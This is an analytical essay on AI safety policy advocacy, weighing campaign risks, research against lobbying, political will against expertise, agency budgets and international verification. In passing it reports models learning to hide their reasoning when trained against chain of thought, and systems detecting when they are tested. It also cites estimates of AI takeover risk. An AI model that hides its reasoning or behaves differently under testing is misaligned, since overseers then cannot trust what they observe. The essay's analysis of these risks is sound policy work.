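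Green-Lowe asks anyone who still doubts that safety rules are good to name a specific harm that could outweigh the benefits. This is a fair request, though for some policies people can name one. He estimates that a strict regime would cost companies about $1 billion a year and the government $60 million. He weighs this against a 0.1% chance of saving a billion lives, which is worth $1 trillion if each life is worth $1 million. On those figures, a year of the regime pays for itself if it has only about a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the disaster. The calculation doesn't settle the matter, because nobody can tell whether a law has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe or of causing one.

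### When asking does harm

Campaigning for a good law can do harm if it makes a better law less likely to pass. Suppose a campaign raises the chance of passing a law worth 3 units of benefit by five percentage points, an expected gain of 0.15. If it also lowers the chance of passing a law worth 8 units by two points, the expected loss is 0.16, and the campaign does slightly more harm than good.

In the United States, a common fear is that one party will reject AI safety because the other has taken it up. Something like this happened when advocates took fairly technical proposals to the Biden administration, which put some of them into its 2023 executive order. Trump revoked the order. Green-Lowe thinks it was careless to push for a measure that only one party supported, especially one that would have made companies report alarming test results but still let them release the model. One of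 his readers replied that the order had made safety testing more visible, and that companies that must report bad results have a strong incentive to avoid them.

Republican opposition has turned out to be real, but not all Republicans share it. Trump still opposes binding rules, and NOTUS found that opinion in Congress on AI largely followed party lines. But a Republican co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, and in 2025 almost every senator of both parties voted against blocking state AI laws. Green-Lowe recommends insisting on sponsors from both parties, hiring staff from both, and giving advocates about four hours' training in how not to sound partisan. The training would not have saved the executive order, whose supporters had mostly kept to technical arguments. It was revoked because only one party's president had signed it. Sponsors from both parties would have helped, but finding them takes time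 that people who expect advanced AI soon don't think they have.

Advocates also fear losing credibility. Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, warned that if even California could not enact a fairly modest bill, lawmakers elsewhere might decide that the case for safety policy was weak. Newsom did veto the bill, SB 1047, but California and New York both enacted disclosure laws within 15 months, so the damage can't have been great. People who warn of catastrophe for years without proposing a law also invite the suspicion that they don't mean it. Green-Lowe also criticises groups that work on catastrophic risk but present themselves as ordinary national-security think tanks. Officials who believe this have no special reason to call these groups in an emergency, and officials who see through it won't trust them. Predicting that something will happen by a certain date is probably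 a greater risk to credibility than backing a bill that fails. An advocate who tells Congress that AI will transform the world in 2027 will find it much harder to get a meeting in 2028 if it hasn't.

Warning people about AI can also lead some of them to build it. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, uses the word "pessimization" for bringing about the opposite of one's goal. He argues that early advocates of AI safety told many people how powerful AI could become but offered them few useful ways to reduce the danger. Much of the resulting interest went into founding the companies that are now racing to build it. He suspects that tests for dangerous abilities will likewise help companies develop those abilities.

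*“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure* replies that Ngo compares real movements with imaginary ones that make no mistakes, when the fair comparison is with what would have happened without them. Some people did hear that AI would be huge and miss the warning about its dangers. But without the early advocates, the people thinking hardest about advanced AI might have been enthusiasts who hardly noticed the risks. In the comments, Ngo accepted that the concept could demoralise people and should not by itself tell anyone what to do. He still hopes to describe the mechanisms precisely and says that failure to do this should count against the idea.

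Nobody can know how AI would have developed without the early warnings. Some founders of the leading companies came from circles that worried about the danger, but Google had strong commercial reasons to build large models anyway. The argument for staying silent is also weaker now that AI is widely known. One version of it still matters in Congress, where some members take artificial general intelligence seriously mainly because they want to beat China to it. Convincing such a member that AI is powerful may lead them to vote for building it faster, though this is less likely if the advocate brings a specific request to the meeting.

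Leicht argues in *Press Play To Continue* that campaigns to pause AI will probably fail and make the politics of AI worse. He was responding to a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to stop the building of data centres. Support for such a pause comes from the left and right edges of politics, and bills backed by such alliances have rarely won over the centre. Moderates can even benefit from attacking a moratorium, because it is an easy way to show that they aren't against technology. Within hours of the bill's introduction, moderate Democrats called it "idiocy" and "China First".

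Leicht is at least as worried about partial success. The alliance includes people whose main concern is jobs, the environment or the power of large companies, and they have bigger lobbies than people worried about catastrophe. He expects that, with an election approaching, they would accept a ban at home and leave the international treaty for later. Computing power, money and researchers would then move abroad, where American voters have no influence over them. A pause without its treaty could therefore increase the danger, whereas a weak climate law usually still cuts some emissions.

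Radical demands sometimes help moderates by making them look reasonable. Leicht saw no chance of that here, because no moderates were asking for a milder pause. By the end of 2026 some people were asking for one, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which called for much less than a ban. The radical demands don't seem to have hurt milder bills, since Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to leave stricter state laws alone. These developments are weak evidence against Leicht, because the Hugging Face attack and the November elections probably changed the politics more than any campaign did. His warning about half-measures holds up better, and it applies to the Sanders–Casar bill, which would pause development in only one country.

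Leicht is willing to ask for laws. He wants disclosure and whistleblower protection now, then independent audits under close oversight, and later some narrow rules based on what the auditors find. In Maas's terms, Leicht objects that the pause campaign is incoherent with everyone else's work.

### The unilateralist's curse

Any advocate can launch a campaign without the others' agreement. In 2016 Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the general problem, which they named the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can take an action alone, a harmful action goes ahead if even one member wrongly judges it good. Suppose ten people are each considering a harmful act, and each independently has a 10% chance of judging it good. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one acts is about 65%.

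The result depends on how many people have to agree. The table's last column shows the opposite problem, in which each person has a 10% chance of rejecting an act that would do good.

| People deciding | Harmful act goes ahead if one person is enough | Harmful act goes ahead if a majority must agree | Good act goes ahead if everyone must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% | 73% |
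| 10 | 65% | 0.015% | 35% |

These figures assume that people make mistakes independently. If all ten rely on the same faulty paper, they will tend to be wrong together, and the chance that a harmful act goes ahead moves back towards 10% however many of them must agree.

Publicity fits the first of these cases, because anyone who knows of a dangerous technique can publish it and publication can't be reversed. Someone considering it would be sensible to ask others who know about the technique why they have kept quiet before concluding that they were too timid.

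Legislation is much closer to majority rule. A federal bill needs both houses of Congress and usually the president, so one mistaken advocate can do little beyond wasting people's time. There are exceptions. An executive order needs the agreement of far fewer people. A single state can also affect the whole country, because a company may follow one state's rules everywhere. If each of the 50 states had a 2% chance of passing a certain harmful law, the chance that at least one would pass it is about 64%. (The same arithmetic helps good laws to get started.)

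Campaigning falls between the two. One group can't pass a moratorium, but it can lead people to associate the idea with everyone who works on AI safety, including those who don't want the association. The unilateralist's curse is therefore a reason for advocates to consult one another about tactics and public messages, but only a weak reason to avoid asking for laws.

Too much deference can also block useful projects. If a useful project needs the approval of ten cautious people, and each of them judges well nine times out of ten, it has about a 35% chance of going ahead. A field with only a few large funders faces some of this risk, because an advocacy group that they all distrust may never open.

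### Research or advocacy

Green-Lowe made the fullest case for advocating policies now in a series of essays in 2025. He used organisations' websites and LinkedIn to count the people working on AI governance in the United States, and found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He thought there should be more advocates than researchers.

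He argues that policy research helps only through the people who use it, much as a surveyor is very useful to a crew of a thousand builders but nearly useless to a crew of two. In his view, officials who pass and enforce laws do the central work, and advocates are one step away because they persuade the officials. People who draft bills are two steps away, people who comment on policy ideas are three, and people who write general theory are at least four. Each step adds another chance that the work will never affect policy. He found many ideas that nobody had turned into a bill.

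He also saw how little some offices knew. In December 2024 he met at least five congressional offices that were surprised that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. The following April an official in a district office asked him for material to help explain what a data centre is. Advanced research doesn't help people who are still learning these basics. Meanwhile, Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, though many of them worked on other subjects.

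Green-Lowe had an interest in the outcome. Most of the large funders in AI safety had declined to fund CAIP, and he was arguing that they should give much more to groups like his. CAIP has since closed for lack of money. His count is also rough. He sorted people by job title and sometimes by what he calls a snap judgement, and he kept the list private. He left out CAIP's ten staff, and including them would lower the ratio of researchers to advocates to about 3.1 to 1. He also left out researchers in Britain, and adding the 64 at the three British organisations he mentions would raise his original ratio to about 4.8 to 1. Researchers clearly outnumbered advocates, but that does not establish how many of each there should be.

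One of Green-Lowe's readers wrote that if researchers could make AI safe cheaply, companies would adopt the method without any law, and that many people found this more plausible than out-lobbying an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars. The reader did not think the argument conclusive and wanted money and effort to go to both technical research and lobbying. Green-Lowe did not object to technical research, since his complaint was about research on governance. Another reader responded to his claim that companies would not really move abroad to escape regulation, saying that they might stay while new investment went to countries with lighter rules.

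According to a former CAIP employee who tried to find out why the group had failed, funders were cautious because they feared that weak advocates would take up officials' limited time, and that a bad campaign could entrench a poor law or make the subject partisan. CAIP had also made mistakes, particularly by hiring too fast. It held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years and got its proposed changes into three draft bills, but the former employee said nobody really knows whether this reduced any danger.

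Green-Lowe describes the value of the whole effort as the quality of its ideas multiplied by the power of its advocacy. Without advocacy, good ideas achieve nothing. But by the same formula, more powerful advocacy for a harmful idea makes the result worse, which weakens his argument. Research that could reveal whether a policy would backfire should therefore come before a large campaign for it. In the earlier worked example, knowing whether the policy would backfire was worth slightly more than the policy itself.

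His levels also make some research look more remote than it was. The report that Newsom commissioned from Li and other researchers would count as commentary on Green-Lowe's scale, three steps from the goal, yet it reached the one person whose signature SB 53 needed. (Newsom might never have asked for it if advocates had not first got SB 1047 onto his desk.)

Green-Lowe is most convincing about measures that would almost certainly help, such as whistleblower protection and incident reporting. More papers on whether these are good ideas would add very little, but briefing an office that has never heard of them might be very useful. He is least convincing about a long moratorium, because people who accept the danger of advanced AI still disagree about whether a moratorium would reduce it.

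### Drafting before a warning shot

Even people who doubt that Congress will act soon can prepare for the day when it wants to. CAIP's main strategy was to get a bill ready, tell people about it, and wait for a crisis. Political scientists use the term "policy window" for a short period when public attention, a ready proposal and a willing majority coincide. Windows also close, as one did after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when Congress dropped the subject of patients' rights after seriously considering a bill on it that summer.

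The Patriot Act became law about six weeks after the same attacks, and it drew heavily on powers the Justice Department had already wanted. Legislators were in a hurry and used the text that was ready. They will probably do the same after an AI disaster, and that text could come from a company, a security agency or a campaigner with a grievance.

Drafting also avoids most of the harms that come from publicly asking for a policy. A group can write a bill without campaigning for it, which gives political parties little to turn against and doesn't require predictions that could later embarrass the group. Drafting also helps settle some doubts about whether a policy would do more harm than good. "License advanced AI" is too vague for anyone to say whether it would backfire. Once a draft specifies who needs a licence, what the agency must find before refusing one, and what happens to a developer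 that moves its training abroad, critics can object to specific provisions, and the drafters can fix the draft or abandon it.

A finished bill saves less time than it seems to. In Green-Lowe's estimate, most of the 29 months between May 2025 and October 2027 would be spent passing the bill through Congress, hiring staff and writing detailed rules, which all come after drafting. Drafters could save more time by preparing the agency's rules along with the bill, and by assigning the agency's work to a body that already has testers, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

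They also can't know what the warning shot will be. The right response may depend on who was behind it, as with the attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, so several short bills would be more useful than a single large one that might not fit. One could cover a developer's own agents breaking into other people's systems, another stolen model weights, and a third help with biological weapons. Each should already contain an expiry date and a right of appeal, because frightened legislators are unlikely to add them.

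Somebody has to keep such drafts up to date as the technology changes. When CAIP closed, its former employee knew of no other advocacy group still developing a comprehensive bill, and compiled a package of CAIP's internal documents for anyone who wanted to try again.

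## Money, staff, legal powers and political will compared with knowledge

A lack of knowledge, capacity or political will can hold back a policy. The binding limit on a particular policy is the one whose removal would change the outcome most if the others stayed the same.

Suppose a licensing law works only if officials know what to require, an agency can carry it out, and those in power are willing to adopt and enforce it. If these conditions are independent and have chances of 80%, 50% and 10%, the law has a 4% chance of working.

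| Limit removed | Chance that the law works |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Knowledge | 5% |
| Capacity | 8% |
| Knowledge and capacity together | 10% |
| Political will | 40% |

Political will is clearly a limit here, but where to put effort also depends on how easily each limit can be moved. Doubling the readiness to act, from 10% to 20%, helps exactly as much as giving the agency everything it needs. Congress can fund inspectors with a vote, but nobody has a reliable way to double political will.

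Sometimes removing any one limit changes nothing. A country with neither inspectors nor the political will to inspect would gain little from acquiring only one of them. In such cases, the test has to consider removing limits in pairs. The test also relies on guesses about what would have happened, so it works best where someone actually removed a limit and others recorded the result.

### How the limits affect one another

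In practice, staff produce knowledge, and knowledge can create political will. For example, the letter from Britain's AI Security Institute apparently helped to change Andy Burnham's mind. Suppose that fully staffing the agency in the worked example also raised two other probabilities, to 90% for officials knowing what to require and to 20% for readiness to act. The law's chance of working would then be 18% instead of 8%.

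A lack of political will can also reduce knowledge. In June 2026 the Trump administration stopped the US testing centre from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The centre's staff kept testing, but Congress and the public learned less from the same spending.

Uncertainty about the centre's needs may have limited its budget. Representative Jay Obernolte thinks it needs close to $100 million a year. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that he proposed that sum in committee but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Transformer gives a different reason, a procedural rule that kept the bill from authorising more than $20 million. If the rule was the real obstacle, even a perfect estimate of the centre's needs would not have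 raised the amount.

### What the agencies have

The US centre began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ. Transformer reports that a loan from a federal technology fund adds about $5 million a year. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), by two officials at the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), puts the centre's budget at $11 million and records that the administration has asked for $28 million for 2027.

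| Body | Yearly budget | Staff | Powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US CAISSI | $10–11 million, plus about $5 million from the loan | Under a third of the British institute's | None; companies agree to tests |
| UK AI Security Institute | Roughly $80–90 million | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | None yet; the government has proposed a power to inspect |
| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget | More than 125 (2025) | Can demand documents and evaluate models; the Commission can fine developers and restrict models |
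| US Bureau of Industry and Security | About $235 million (fiscal 2026) | Several hundred | Can require or refuse export licences and punish violations |
| For comparison: training GPT-4 | More than $100 million, once | – | – |

The range for the British budget comes from two comparisons. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the US centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget, and Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times the American funding, counting the loan. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, has the largest budget in the table, but that money covers every controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts. The EU AI Office's staff also work on promoting AI and on the rest of the AI Act.

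Training GPT-4 cost as much as Congress gives the US centre in ten years, according to the figure Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave in 2023. Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4.

Neither the British nor the American institute can compel a company to do anything, so comparing them gives some idea of what money can achieve without legal powers. Transformer reports that the developers' safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American one. More money and staff probably explain part of this. But the British institute also has better access to people in power. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser.

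The American centre has no permanent leader. The White House removed one director in April after four days in the job, and the next resigned after a few months. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Some critics fear that the White House will soften the centre's findings to suit the industry, ABC News reports, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre influence and money.

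The American government is rich enough that spending $100 million a year is mostly a question of priority. The administration's request for 2027 would raise the centre's budget by $17 million while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes by about $115 million overall. Skilled staff are harder to get, because companies pay more. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that he wants to recruit testers for short "tours of duty". This might work, but the agency would have to keep replacing people who have just learned the job.

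### Duties that agencies did not carry out

Passing a law doesn't guarantee that officials will carry it out. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) checked whether US agencies had carried out a statute and two executive orders from 2019 and 2020, meant to promote AI and govern the federal government's own use of it. In October and November 2022, they searched public sources for evidence on each of the 45 requirements they identified, and could verify implementation of fewer than 40%. The statute contained four duties with deadlines, and agencies had met none of them. One was to estimate how many AI specialists each agency needed, so the government didn't know the size of its shortage.

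Lawrence and colleagues also checked two of the requirements agency by agency. Of 41 agencies that probably had to publish a plan for regulating AI, only five did. The health department named 11 laws that let it regulate uses of AI, while the energy department wrote "None" in every section. Of 49 agencies and sub-agencies known to use AI, 23 had not published the required list of their uses. Customs and Border Protection had a public website about its facial recognition system, but its parent department's list omitted the system.

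Some agencies may have done work they didn't publish, although many of their duties were to publish. Lawrence and colleagues mainly blame a shortage of expertise, staff and leadership, made worse by vague instructions. They also say agencies may have taken one of the orders less seriously because Trump signed it a few weeks before leaving office.

Later events suggest that low priority mattered at least as much as a lack of resources. In the few months after the first version of the findings came out in December 2022, at least eight agencies, including the Treasury and the transportation department, published a list or an explanation. They are unlikely to have hired many specialists in that time. Some may have been about to publish anyway, but the attention was probably enough to prompt others.

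Judging whether a new model is safe to release takes far more skill than listing a department's software, so a regulator of advanced AI would run short of expertise much sooner than an agency compiling such a list. Lawrence and colleagues cite an estimate that about 60% of people who earned doctorates in machine learning in 2020 went into industry and less than 2% into government. Agencies have since become better at listing their AI uses. The Brookings Institution (2026) found that the number they reported rose fivefold between 2023 and 2025, to more than 3,600 across 41 agencies, but it still considers implementation highly uneven.

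### Trial results that cities did not use

Organisations often don't act even on evidence they have gathered themselves. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities ran with a team of behavioural scientists between 2015 and 2019. In one trial, a city sent some people its usual letter about an unpaid traffic fine and others a simpler letter, then compared how many paid within three months. From March 2021 the researchers asked every department involved whether it had since used any of the new versions it had tested, and found that departments had done so in 27% of the trials.

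Cities adopted 30% of the changes that had a clear positive effect, only slightly more than the 25% they adopted of those that had no effect or did harm. In a policy brief, DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024) report that experts had predicted 47% for the clear successes. But the sample was too small to rule out a real effect of evidence. Adoption rose from 17% in the third of trials with the smallest benefits to 38% in the third with the largest, though that difference could still be due to chance.

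Whether the city had been sending a similar message before the trial mattered much more. Cities kept the change in 14 of 21 trials that modified an existing message, but kept the new message in only 6 of 52 trials that created one. After most trials of new messages, they sent nothing. The cost of paper and postage doesn't explain the gap, which was similar for online messages and also appeared between trials in the same city. The researchers put it down to organisational inertia. If a letter already goes out every month, somebody only has to change the wording, but a new letter needs somebody to take on the job of sending it.

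The researchers also asked two groups of city employees what would most help them adopt successful changes. One group had worked on 25 trials in which the city dropped a version that had done some good. The other was 45 officials from outside the trials. Both groups rated having decision-makers treat the change as a priority as a key factor, ahead of money, staffing and training, and they ranked stronger evidence and simple reminders last. Employees may find it easier to blame their superiors than themselves, but their answers fit the pattern in the trials.

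Cities might adopt useful trial results more readily than governments adopt rules for AI companies, because nobody lobbies against a clearer letter about a traffic fine. But agencies have a legal duty to carry out statutes, and cities have no such duty to act on their trials. The finding about inertia should apply to both. DellaVigna and colleagues' reanalysis of the Brazilian experiment on tax reminders also found a larger effect in places that already sent some reminder, although another explanation could fit those data.

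A government that wants reports of break-ins by AI agents would therefore do well to add a question to the forms companies already use to report cyberattacks. A separate reporting system would need its own staff and budget, and officials might stop using it once ministers lost interest.

### Segerie's argument that will is the main limit

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argues in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that governments already know enough to act. In his view, developers leave known safety practices unused, competition discourages them from changing, and politicians don't force them to because few politicians believe the danger is real. He describes four levels of a policymaker's political will: knowing that serious people see a large problem, being convinced of it, working on it, and championing it even at some sacrifice. He estimates that about three members of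 Congress have reached the fourth level.

Segerie's evidence about companies includes ratings by SaferAI, an organisation that scores how developers manage risk. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 35%. A company that combined the best practices of all the developers would have scored 59%. Segerie also notes that Anthropic has accidentally and repeatedly trained its models against their chain of thought, which can teach a model to hide its reasoning. He quotes Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, who thinks that about 40 known measures, none of which seems very hard, would probably remove much of the risk from misaligned AI. Shlegeris has become much less hopeful that companies have the time or willingness to adopt them.

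The ratings partly support Segerie. Anthropic could have gained 24 points by copying its competitors, without any new research. No developer had earned the remaining 41 points, but someone may still have known how. SaferAI can only score companies against existing standards, so the ratings don't measure how much safety depends on discoveries that nobody has made.

The main objection is that known practices may not be enough for more capable systems. One reader doubted they would achieve even most of what is needed. Another pointed out that future models may keep learning after release, which could make many of today's tests useless. Segerie agrees with the point about tests and concedes that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. He claims only that cheap measures would reduce the risk from current and near-term systems, and that using these measures would show whether they were failing.

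This answer is good for incident reports and outside tests, which produce evidence, but less convincing for a system that can detect when people are testing it. Lack of political will seems to be the main limit on applying known practices to present models. For systems much more capable than their overseers, even a fully willing government would not know what to require.

Segerie concludes that additional effort should go into persuading perhaps 100 to 1,000 influential people rather than into more research. He discloses that he runs a think tank that does this work. Some of his evidence suggests that persuasion is slow. He cites a study by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes very slightly, by about 0.08 standard deviations, and infers that advocates must keep coming back. But if each meeting achieves so little, even people who agree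 with him about the main limit on policy might get more from training agency staff or building verification equipment.

### Greenblatt's estimates

Segerie cites estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, to indicate what political will could achieve. Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world continues roughly as it is, with perhaps ten people in each company trying to put safety measures in place, and at about 7% under a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown. He later raised the 7% estimate to about 19%, using somewhat different definitions.

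These are one person's judgements. Segerie says Greenblatt has a good record of forecasting AI's abilities, but nobody has a record of forecasting AI takeovers, because none has happened. The revision also nearly tripled the estimate of the risk that would remain under strong effort, so such estimates can change a lot.

| Greenblatt's estimate | Risk under weak effort | Risk under strong effort | Reduction |
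|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 45% | 7% | 84% |
| Later | 45% | 19% | 58% |

Both pairs support the view that effort matters a great deal. In the later pair, much more of the risk would have to be reduced through better knowledge, because the chance of a takeover would still be almost one in five even after an agreement that no government is close to signing. Greenblatt thinks that carrying out such a plan almost perfectly could roughly halve the remaining risk. Part of the benefit comes from giving safety researchers more time, so the whole reduction can't be credited to political will rather than knowledge.

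### DNA synthesis screening

Some companies make DNA to order for laboratories. They can screen each order by checking it against the sequences of dangerous viruses and toxins, and by checking who the customer is. An attacker with a chatbot's advice would still need the physical DNA, so screening can protect people even if an AI developer's safeguards fail. Segerie calls screening the standard example of how slowly governments adopt obvious, fairly cheap measures. The Trump administration supports it in its AI Action Plan, but he noted in 2026 that it was still not mandatory.

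Screeners' knowledge has gaps. In 2025 scientists at Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that some screening programs missed them. After their makers improved them, the programs caught most of the redesigned sequences. But screening doesn't have to be perfect to be worth requiring, and many large suppliers have done it voluntarily since 2009.

Lack of political will is the main limit on DNA screening in the United States. Suppliers are under no general requirement to screen, so even if the remaining technical gaps were closed, a supplier could still sell DNA without screening, and extra inspectors would have no such requirement to enforce. If a majority in Congress cared enough, it could pass a law obliging every American supplier to do what the careful ones already do. The problem seems to be low priority more than strong opposition.

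### Enforcing the EU's rules for general-purpose models

Segerie fears that the European Commission may impose no meaningful penalties under the AI Act, even on companies that plainly break the rules. He points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, where he sees barely any strong enforcement. The Commission did fine X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million under that law in December 2025, about two years after opening its investigation. Later that month, the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the country.

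Suppose the Commission became completely determined to punish violations but gained no staff. It would still have to prove a violation by a company with far more engineers and plenty of lawyers. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks even with the company's cooperation. If the AI Office instead gained 100 specialists and nothing else changed, it could quickly send more detailed requests for information and evaluate more models. Developers might correct some problems just because someone competent was asking. (Segerie himself accepts that a request for information can be a subtler tool than a fine.)

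A shortage of staff is therefore probably the main limit at present. Political will is likely to become the main limit when officials have a strong case against a large American developer and commissioners must decide whether a fine is worth a dispute with Washington. The length of the X investigation suggests this could happen in 2028 or later, so a lack of large fines in 2027 would be only weak evidence that Europe lacked the political will to impose them.

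### The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic

The United States had the legal power to make Anthropic suspend access to Mythos and Fable, and used it quickly. Its testing centre also had relevant knowledge. The centre seems to have tested the model days before the suspension, but the results apparently had little influence, according to Transformer.

The Commerce Department formally made the decision. In Transformer's account, the outcome depended on a struggle between people with access to Trump, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, his chief of staff Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Wiles and Bessent then pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also pays for work on AI safety, and much of its account relies on other news reports.)

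More testers or a better report would probably have changed little, because the decision-makers weren't relying on the tests they had. A lack of political will did limit the government, even though its leaders were willing to act against a company. They were unwilling to commit to a rule about which findings would justify imposing or lifting a restriction. Lifting the controls within weeks was right if the models were safe enough to release, but the government has published too little for outsiders to tell whether they were.

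If a statute made officials publish the centre's findings with each such order, its work would matter no matter who influenced the president. But Trump would have to sign the law or Congress would have to override his veto, and the lack of political will that caused the problem also makes it harder to pass the law.

### A verified international slowdown

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which Greenblatt and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is a detailed scenario of how governments might handle advanced AI well. Segerie points out that the scenario depends on the United States and China reaching an agreement by 2029.

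If engineers found a way to check reliably what every large data centre was doing without exposing any secrets, and nothing else changed, Trump would probably still oppose global regulation, although the method would remove one respectable reason for refusing. If instead both leaders badly wanted a slowdown but had only today's methods, their countries could slow the most visible training runs, but neither could be sure what the other's remaining chips were being used for. Segerie thinks basic methods are already good enough to start.

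The main obstacle to starting an AI slowdown is a lack of political will. If one began, limited knowledge would soon threaten it, because a slowdown that neither side can properly verify may collapse at the first serious accusation of cheating. Verification is worth working on now, even though an agreement is unlikely, because an alarming AI incident could change leaders' minds within days, whereas engineers may need years to develop equipment that both sides trust.

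Setting up an inspectorate would also take time. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, opened in 1957, nearly four years after President Eisenhower proposed it. At that pace, an AI inspectorate proposed in early 2027 would open towards the end of 2030, after the scenario's deadline year had ended.
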